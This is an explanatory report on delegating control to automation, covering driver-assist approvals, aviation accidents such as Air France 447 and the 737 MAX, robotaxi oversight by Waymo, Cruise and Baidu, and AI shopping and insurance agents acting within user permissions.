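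Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that the RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far its FSD system may exceed the speed limit. In a 50 km/h zone, the system can now drive at up to 55 km/h, down from 75. Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany's transport ministry criticised the old name as misleading. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, expects member states to vote on EU-wide approval, possibly on 15 December, according to its *Q&A* (2026).

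The public can do little to check the evidence for the European approval. Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to remain sealed. Regulators can still set limits and withdraw approval, but outside researchers cannot test whether the monitoring keeps drivers attentive.

### Hands off and eyes off

Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, both Level 2 systems, let drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped roads but use cameras to check that they are still watching the road. Britain approved BlueCruise for motorways in 2023.

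Drivers may look away only with an approved Level 3 system, in the places and conditions for which the authorities have approved it.

| Place | Legal position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Drivers may turn to other activities on motorways while an approved system drives | Mercedes, up to 95 km/h; BMW, up to 60 km/h |
| Japan | Similar rules since 2020 | Honda, in slow motorway traffic, from 2021 |
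| California and Nevada | State authorities permit approved systems on certain roads | Mercedes, up to 40 mph |
| China | The government granted its first permits in December 2025, for certain cars and roads | Changan and Arcfox |
| Britain | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for such systems, but the government does not plan to implement it fully until 2027 | None |

Drivers must still stay awake and able to take over. The main international standard, UN Regulation 157, gives them time to respond by requiring the car to keep driving after it signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, unless there is a severe failure. At 95 km/h, it travels 264 metres in that time. The car must also brake by itself for an imminent collision, whereas Uber's software in Tempe left that task to the operator.

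This arrangement fits the research on takeover times much better than Level 2 does, but it is expensive and works in few conditions. German newspapers reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving its Level 3 system out of the updated S-Class, partly because few customers wanted it. Carmakers can sell a Level 2 system that covers many more roads, because the driver handles what the software cannot.

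### Air France 447

Airline pilots usually have more time than drivers to take over from the automation, but more time does not guarantee that they succeed. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Air France Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

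According to the French investigators' final report of 2012, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and did not identify the problem either. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft kept falling and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection. All 228 people on board died.

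The crew had nearly a hundred times the average takeover time in the driving experiments. They had full formal authority and working controls, but they could not tell what the aircraft was doing. They had to work out in seconds what the automation had been managing for hours, in darkness, with unfamiliar handling and several alerts at once. They had never practised flying by hand at that altitude with unreliable speed readings.

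The design of the stall warning also misled the crew. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the data behind the warning as invalid, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning started again. The automation had failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, and the crew knew at once that the autopilot was off, but they did not know what to do next.

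### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software counteracted the pilots' inputs. The aircraft's larger engines changed its handling when the nose was high, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle at which the wings met the air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose as too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again five seconds after the pilot corrected it.

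Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, with the approval of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction as a familiar fault, a runaway stabiliser, and begin to respond within about four seconds. It did not test how they would react when a failed sensor also set off several other alerts.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft had developed the same fault on a flight the night before, when an off-duty pilot was also in the cockpit. That crew found the switches that cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Pilots could therefore take over from the system, but they may have needed an extra person who was not busy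 working the controls.

After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to such a fault, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. When a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, the crew cut electric power to the stabiliser as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it back by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The instructions issued after the first crash had not given the crew a reliable way to regain control, though US investigators argued that the crew's failure to control their speed had also contributed.

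Authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, and the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per event and never push harder than pilots can overcome with the control column. Pilots must now practise with it in a simulator. In 2022 a jury acquitted a former Boeing test pilot, the only individual US prosecutors charged over the crashes.

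### Why automated flight is still so safe

Both cases are exceptions to a very good safety record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Airliners became much more automated between those periods, so heavy automation is compatible with very safe flying.

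The record does not show how much of the improvement came from automation, because engines also became more reliable, forecasts improved, and new instruments began to warn crews about nearby terrain and other aircraft. These warnings are a form of automation too, but they leave the response to the pilots. Automation may also have prevented many accidents that do not appear in the statistics.

Training makes airline supervision different from supervision in a car. Two pilots check each other's work, and airlines test them in simulators, usually every six to twelve months. After Air France 447 and other accidents, regulators required more practice in recovering from stalls, and since 2019 US airline pilots have had to practise full stalls in simulators. This training does not guarantee that pilots keep their manual skills over a whole career.

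Design also gives pilots more room for mistakes. A cruising airliner is usually several kilometres from the nearest aircraft and about ten kilometres above the ground, so most faults leave time for a checklist. Critical systems have backups, and investigators can require changes to every aircraft of a type after one crash. A motorist may have 85 metres of road in which to react, with no second driver to help and no practice. In the United States, FSD costs $99 a month, and a new subscriber can start supervising it without taking a test.

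## Vehicles with no driver on board

A driver supervising Tesla's software can still brake, but a passenger in a robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying customers, cannot. Some robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. Control therefore depends on people outside the car and on limits they set before the trip. Robotaxis operate at Level 4, which means the software must bring the car to a safe stop by itself when it cannot handle a situation. Whether a stop is safe depends on where the car is, and in several of the best-known failures the car stopped, or moved off again, in the wrong place.

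### Who decides what on a trip

A passenger who orders a ride in San Francisco from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, chooses the destination. Waymo has already decided which streets its cars may use, what weather they may run in and how much room they leave around cyclists. The software picks the route and controls the steering and brakes. If it cannot determine how to get past a blocked lane, it can request advice from a remote employee. A police officer can wave the car to a stop, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend Waymo's permit.

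| Party | Sets limits | Sees | Intervenes in time | Undoes | Withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Destination | The road and a screen | Can request a stop, but cannot steer or brake | Can change the destination | Can get out once the car stops |
| Company | Service area, weather limits, driving policy | Sensor data and logs | Can pause a service, but not prevent a collision seconds away | Can correct software across the fleet | Can take every car off the road |
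| Remote staff | None | Images from a car that needs help | Can advise; a few can move a stopped car | Can suggest a new path | No power over the fleet |
| Police | Road closures and directions | What happens on the street | Can block a car, or direct it if the software recognises the signals | Can have a stalled car towed | Can stop one car, but not the service |
| Regulator | Permit conditions | Company reports, mostly after the event | Usually takes days to months | Can press for a recall | Can suspend or revoke a permit |

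Passengers have the least control. Tesla's Cybercab has a button that stops the car and connects the passenger to an operator, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026). Such a button helps only if stopping is safer than carrying on. In May 2026 a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through a motorway construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade told CBS News that he thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the motorway and pulled into a residential street.

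People who walk or cycle on the same streets have even less say, since they never agreed to use the service. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas within a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, state agencies grant the permits, and cities cannot block them. San Francisco officials objected in 2023 when Waymo and its rival Cruise sought to charge for driverless rides at all hours, but the state's utilities commission approved the plan.

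### How much driving has no driver

Most figures on the scale of driverless travel come from the companies. Waymo reported earlier this year that it provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, and it now serves 15 markets (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and they add about 50 million every quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). Waymo does not publish exact fleet sizes (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026), but it reported 3,000 vehicles in February and recalled nearly 3,900 in June.

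Reports that operators file with California's regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, the most in any month so far. Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars carried no passenger for nearly half the distance they drove. Mileage therefore overstates how much transport Waymo provides, although the empty miles still put pedestrians at risk.

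The Chinese internet company Baidu runs Apollo Go. In October it counted 30 cities where the service operates or is only being tested. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had passed 390 million in total. Both figures include cars with a safety driver. In August, Baidu (2026) reported more than 240 million fully driverless kilometres, or about 150 million miles.

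Tesla's service is much smaller. It began carrying paying passengers in Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. Centrum.cz counts just over 40 Cybercabs, while ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) gives about 1,000. The lower figure fits better with The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026), which describes a small fleet. Tesla also uses Model Y cars, some with a human safety monitor on board. Amazon's Zoox in the United States and Pony.ai and WeRide in China also run robotaxis.

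All of this is tiny compared with ordinary traffic. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's 50 million a quarter is roughly one mile in every 16,000. Its total driverless mileage up to June equals about 45 minutes of driving nationwide. The share is larger locally, since Waymo has more than 1,000 cars working in Los Angeles alone.

Driverless trains are a much older example of this delegation. Kobe in Japan opened an automated line in 1981 and Lille in France in 1983, and by 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities. Metro operators control the whole setting, with fences and platform doors to keep people off the track, signals to keep trains apart, and control room staff who can halt every train at once. Passengers in a stopped train may be uncomfortable, but no other train will run into it. A robotaxi company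 cannot clear the road around its cars, so a car that halts can leave its passenger exposed to traffic in the middle lane of a ring road.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

Every large robotaxi company employs people who assist its cars remotely. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to seven developers of automated vehicles to ask what these workers do. His office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) on their answers. Remote staff usually step in when the software cannot proceed or has low confidence about how to proceed. They give guidance, approval or clarification while the software continues to steer, brake and accelerate.

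If traffic cones block the lane and the software finds two possible ways round them, it stops or slows the car and sends camera images and a question to a remote assistant. Waymo's assistants can suggest a path or a lane, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo adds in *Advice, not control* (2026) that they do not continuously watch any vehicle and that the software can reject their advice. Waymo told Congress that only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car (The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla gives its remote staff more power. It told Markey that they can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

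In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Human Progress (2026), a website that documents improvements in living standards, concludes from this ratio that the system handles the vast majority of situations without human input. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

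The ratio is only weak evidence of how often Waymo's cars need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo gave about 400,000 rides a week at the time, so its staff had up to 106 seconds for each ride. If a typical answer takes 30 seconds and staff are busy half the time, they could answer about 700,000 requests a week, or one for every 5.7 miles that the fleet drove. Waymo's cars clearly drive themselves most of the time, but its staffing fits either a request on nearly every trip or requests on very few. Knowing how often staff step in would settle the question, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

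Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for its centres in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. At 30 mph, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so it moves almost 7 metres while an image and its answer cross the network, not counting the time a person needs to think. This hardly matters if the car has already stopped, but research cited by Markey's office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. Tesla, the company whose staff may drive remotely, gave no figures on delay.

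Markey also objects that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need only a local driving licence. Waymo replies that it trains them in American road rules. The larger dispute is whether advice is a form of control. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers of some kind, and that the question should be whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together.

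A case involving a school bus supports Koopman's view. US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop sign extended. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo passed such a bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The assistant had no formal authority over the car, and Waymo's software can reject any advice. But the software requests help when its own judgement is uncertain, which leaves it poorly placed to recognise a bad answer, and in this case the assistant's answer determined what the car did.

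### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, and counted them regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, they used police records and mileage estimates from the areas where Waymo operated, and gave more weight to the places where its cars drove most.

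The researchers had to adjust the human crash rate in two ways to make it comparable with Waymo's. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo's figures count each of its vehicles separately, so the benchmark must also count vehicles, or human driving would look about twice as safe as it is in such collisions. The researchers also raised the human rate to account for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that police records miss 32 per cent of crashes with injuries.

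Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. For crashes with serious injuries, the reduction was 85 per cent, but the interval was 39 to 99 per cent because there were so few such crashes.

Waymo's later figures, which El Español reports, cover 271.3 million miles, almost five times the distance in the earlier figures. They show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 182 crashes, compared with roughly 1,020 expected at the benchmark rate. If the benchmark is exact, allowing for random variation in the crash count gives a range of about 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction.

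The human benchmark is the larger source of doubt. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent. The advantage would disappear only if the human rate were more than five times too high, and none of the known weaknesses is nearly that large.

The comparison is still with the average of everyone on the road, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re made a stricter comparison, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had about 90 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent car models with modern safety equipment. That result rests on only two claims against Waymo, and neither study is independent of the company. However, the Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data and reports in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on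 freeways* (2026) that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. The number of accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added vehicles, so residents may notice more crashes even though the rate is falling.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether driverless cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. A fair comparison would have to count such crashes for both Waymo and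 human drivers, and would need many more miles.

Koopman's argument also applies to these crash figures, which measure the software together with its remote staff, much as Tesla's figures for supervised driving measure the software together with the driver. If Waymo assigned each remote assistant twice as many cars, its past record would be a less reliable guide to its future safety.

There is less evidence on other companies. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, claimed in November that Apollo Go's safety record is about ten times that of human drivers (Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately*, 2026). Baidu also reports one airbag deployment for every 14.4 million driverless kilometres, which implies about 17 deployments in all. This rate cannot support Li's claim without a human benchmark for the same Chinese streets.

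### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began its normal response, pulling over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

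Cruise's engineers had decided in advance that the car should pull over after a minor collision, which is usually sensible. The rule failed here because the software did not detect that someone was under the car. A human driver might also have been unsure what had happened, but would probably have got out to look.

Cruise employees met regulators the day after the crash and played, or tried to play, a video of it, but did not tell them about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, and that internet trouble had interrupted the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

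The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, saying the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November 2024 the company admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The following month General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

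California could thus withdraw the delegation completely, and the company's owner later made this permanent. The regulator was weaker at finding out what had happened, because it depended on the company for the most important evidence.

### Fleets that stop

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its software to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. At some junctions, however, the software also requested confirmation from remote staff. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog. Cars waited in the road for answers and blocked already disrupted traffic. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

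Waymo's explanation suggests a shortage of human attention, while SlashGear takes the episode as proof that Waymo depends on a robust internet connection. In a hypothetical example of such a shortage, ten assistants who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal evening, 10 requests arrive each minute and no car waits. If 60 arrive each minute, 400 are waiting after ten minutes, and a car that sends a new request will wait 20 minutes for an answer.

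A company can prevent such blockages by employing more assistants or by letting the software proceed with fewer checks. Extra assistants would have little to do on normal days. Waymo chose mainly to change the software, giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. That reduces the chance of a blockage but gives the software more authority in the same conditions where Waymo had wanted a human check.

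A larger stoppage followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. At around 9 p.m., more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the road because of what police called a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody came, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, spoke to an employee and got out. Others stayed inside because traffic was passing on both sides. Some spent nearly two hours in their cars, according to local media reports cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

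Police reported no injuries. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 vehicles, while the Los Angeles Times gives that number for Baidu's whole fleet and only hundreds for the city. At least some of the cars seem to have kept working, but the company's emergency response was too small for the number that stopped.

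A commentary on the Chinese portal ifeng (凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日*, 2026) attributes the stoppage to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered an automatic halt. It also reports that other drivers hit some of the stationary cars. Baidu has not confirmed the cause and by early September had published no detailed explanation, although its cars had returned to some suburbs of Wuhan in August (FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*, 2026).

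*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities resumed new robotaxi authorisations in July after suspending them for several months. A draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote help with its own systems. A single fault can stop a hundred robotaxis at the same time, whereas human drivers break down and block roads individually.

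### Software fixes that did not hold

A company can correct a fault in all its robotaxis with one software update, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver overnight. Waymo's attempts to fix two faults show how much this advantage helps in practice.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they had passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. Such a recall usually means a software update, and the cars stay on the road. The school district in Austin had reported at least 19 such incidents, including several after Waymo first changed the software. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. The case in which the software relied on a remote assistant's wrong answer happened in January, after the recall and the software update.

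The second fault concerned construction zones on motorways. Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars, after more than a dozen had driven into closed work zones. After the service resumed, three of its cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near San Francisco on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down.

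The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California motorways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended motorway rides in other states as well, where the order did not apply. Nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident, and Waymo's injury statistics remain very good. But an average over hundreds of millions of miles can hide a situation that the software rarely meets and handles badly, even though road workers are in it every day.

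The order also shows that a regulator can withdraw part of a delegation. Waymo may still carry passengers on ordinary streets and test on motorways with a trained person at the wheel. The DMV will not lift the restriction until Waymo shows that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. This time the regulator acted within a week of the first incident, but the police officer on Interstate 280 had to intervene with his own car.

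### Who is legally the driver

Traffic law traditionally puts duties on the person at the wheel. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 transfers many of them to companies. Each vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Passengers are no more responsible for the driving than they would be in an ordinary taxi.

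The Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparisons, since many crashes involve people who are neither. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give regulators false or misleading safety information, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. Most of the Act does not apply yet, but Baidu is already testing in London with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft.

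American states have chosen different answers.

| Place | Who counts as the driver or answers for the driving |
|---|---|
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system |
| Arizona | The system itself, although the company receives the traffic ticket |
| California | The company that put the system into operation, if nobody is in the driver's seat |
| Shenzhen, China | The vehicle's owner or manager, who can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect |

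Naming a driver is of limited use if the police cannot enforce the rules. For a long time, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. Since July 2026 they have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which also goes to the DMV. Companies must also direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an electronic warning from the emergency services, so the police can intervene in a whole fleet at once. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required commercial operators to obtain state authorisation, which it can suspend or revoke if their vehicles endanger the public.

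China's national traffic law is still written for human drivers, so cities such as Shenzhen have written their own rules. The proposed safety standard would govern how driverless cars behave, but not who is liable when they fail.

The US Congress has not passed a general law on driverless vehicles. The House of Representatives approved one in 2017, but the Senate did not. A draft that a House committee considered in February 2026 would let each manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that do not meet standards written for human drivers, up from 2,500. For now, the states mostly regulate driving while NHTSA regulates the vehicle.

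In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with the rules and NHTSA can check afterwards, whereas European authorities approve cars before sale. NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on 4 September, the day after the Cybercab service began, to examine how Tesla had certified a car with no steering wheel or pedals under rules written for cars that have both. Abraham (2026) reports in *Tesla's Driverless Cybercab Was Already Operating In Austin* that NHTSA has begun eight sets of rule changes for such vehicles, but the existing standards apply until it finishes them.

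Markey has also asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). No federal standard yet limits how many cars one assistant may serve or how long a car may wait for an answer.

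## Assistants and software agents that act for their users

A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination and leaves the driving to a company. Someone who tells a software agent to find cheaper insurance delegates in much the same way, but the agent also spends that person's money and makes statements in their name. Unlike a loan applicant, the user of an agent chose the system and wrote its instructions. How much control this gives the user depends on how far the instructions limit what the software does.

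### Four kinds of help

| Kind of help | Example | What the user decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a command | A voice assistant sets a timer | The action | What the words meant |
| Ranking options | A navigation app shows three routes | Which option to take | Which options appear, and in what order |
| Preparing an action for approval | A shopping agent fills a basket | Whether to go ahead | What goes in the basket |
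| Acting within standing permissions | An automated investment service rebalances a portfolio | The goal and the limits | Each action and its timing |

Many products give more than one kind of help. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, has almost nothing to decide when a user says "set a timer for ten minutes", but "order paper towels" leaves it to choose the brand, pack size and price. It chooses by ranking products, and the user may never hear that ranking.

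A voice assistant also has to establish who is speaking. In January 2017 a television presenter in San Diego repeated the words of a six-year-old who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa. Viewers then complained that their own devices had tried to order one. Amazon lets customers require a spoken code for purchases or turn off voice purchasing, but customers have to set up these protections themselves.

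Navigation apps estimate travel times partly from the movement of other people's phones and use those estimates to rank routes. Drivers can ignore the ranking, but residents along the route have no say in it. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 side streets to most outside drivers at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them.

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, have acted on standing permissions for more than a decade. A client answers questions about goals and tolerance for losses, and the service assigns a mix of funds. Suppose the client invests £10,000, with 60 per cent in shares and 40 per cent in bonds. If the shares rise by a quarter and the bonds stay level, the portfolio is worth £11,500, of which £7,500 is in shares. The software then sells £600 of shares and buys bonds to restore the 60 per cent target. The client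 approved only the target, not the individual trades, but could work out each trade in advance. Users of AI agents often cannot predict what the agent will do in this way, because it chooses its own steps.

A client still depends on the service to apply its rules. In 2018 the SEC fined the robo-adviser Wealthfront $250,000, partly over a strategy of selling investments at a loss to reduce clients' tax bills. US tax law generally denies this benefit to anyone who buys the same investment back within 30 days. Wealthfront had told clients it would monitor their accounts for such purchases but did not, and they occurred in at least 31 per cent of accounts using the strategy.

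### How ranking and defaults steer a choice

The economist Raluca Ursu studied hotel searches on Expedia, a travel site that had shown some customers hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), she found that a higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but didn't affect whether they booked it once they had opened its page. An agent that reads 40 insurance quotes and presents three has more influence over which options the user considers than Expedia's list does, since the user may have no way to see the other 37.

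Defaults, the options that apply if the user does nothing, influence what people choose. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found a substantial average effect that varied widely between settings. Google Maps has used a default to reduce emissions since 2021, when it began selecting the lowest-emission route in the United States if the arrival time was about the same.

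A default can also serve the company that sets it. The robo-adviser run by Charles Schwab, a US broker, charged no advisory fee. Clients formally chose their level of risk, but Schwab decided how much of each portfolio to keep in cash, between 6 and 29.4 per cent. Schwab's bank lent out the cash and earned more interest than it paid to clients. If other investments return 6 per cent and cash returns 1 per cent, keeping a tenth of a £10,000 portfolio in cash costs the client £50 a year. In 2022 the SEC found that Schwab's own data showed the cash would reduce clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab paid $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

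Mills expects the same issue with AI agents that search and buy. Whoever owns the agent may influence which products people see, how the agent ranks them and which company profits. The model can also add a bias that nobody intended. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues tested AI shopping agents in a mock online store, varying the position, price and labels of the products. The agents' choices changed with a product's position on the page, and different models favoured different positions. A user who switched models could therefore get a different product from the same instruction.

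### Renewing a car insurance policy for less than £600

Suppose Priya's car insurance is about to end and her insurer wants £640 to renew it. She tells an AI agent to renew it for less than £600 and gives the agent access to her e-mail and a payment card. Her adult son also drives the car at weekends. The agent finds two policies below her limit. Each has an excess, which is the part of a claim that Priya would pay herself.

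| Policy | Price | Excess | Son covered | Average yearly cost with a 10% chance of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy, renewed | £640 | £250 | Yes | £665 |
| Policy A | £560 | £750 | No | £635 |
| Policy B | £595 | £250 | Yes | £620 |

An agent looking for the lowest price buys policy A. It has followed Priya's instruction, but her son is no longer insured. It would be illegal for him to drive the car or for her to let him. Even without him driving, policy B would cost her less on average if her chance of a claim were above 7 per cent. Priya had never mentioned her son or the excess because people renewing a policy usually assume the cover will stay the same.

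Her permission also has to cover how the agent answers the insurer's questions, such as how far she drives each year and where she parks overnight. The agent can search her e-mail for the answers, ask her or guess. If it enters 6,000 miles when she drives 12,000, the price falls, but the insurer may later reduce or refuse a claim. Under a cautious permission, the agent could submit only answers it finds in her documents or gets from her.

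The spending limit can fail as well. Policy A may be available for £54 a month, which is £648 a year, even though each payment is far below £600. If the insurer's website freezes and the agent tries again, it may buy the policy twice for £560 each time. A limit on the total, rather than on each payment, would stop the second purchase. Priya's old policy may also renew automatically unless someone cancels it.

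Before the payment goes through, Priya's bank may check her identity. UK rules generally require two separate kinds of proof for an online payment, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint. The approval applies to a particular amount and recipient. If her banking app asks her to approve £560 to an insurer, she can confirm the price, but the screen shows nothing about her son, so she lacks the one fact she needs. A list of differences between the old and new policies would help her more than another fingerprint check.

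Priya's refund depends on when she notices the problem. A British consumer can usually cancel a new car policy within 14 days, though the insurer may charge for the days of cover and its own costs. If Priya discovers the problem only when her son crashes in the seventh month, cancelling does not help her.

She can improve the instruction by asking for the same drivers and cover, an excess of no more than £300 and a total price below £600. The agent would then buy policy B. But this requires her to know which terms matter, and she was using an agent partly to avoid studying them.

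### How agents pay

An agent could type a user's card number into a website, but then neither the shop nor the bank could tell whether the user or a program was paying. Card networks and technology companies have built several schemes to address this.

Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, extend tokenisation, which replaces a card number with a token that works only in certain circumstances, for example on one phone. These schemes can assign a token to a particular agent. The network can then recognise the agent's payments, apply limits the user has set and cancel the token without replacing the card.

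Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, is designed mainly to prove what the user agreed to. In its original design, a user who is present signs a "cart mandate" with the exact items and price. A user who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance, setting out what the agent may buy and under what conditions. The signatures are cryptographic, so nobody can change a mandate later without detection. A third record shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

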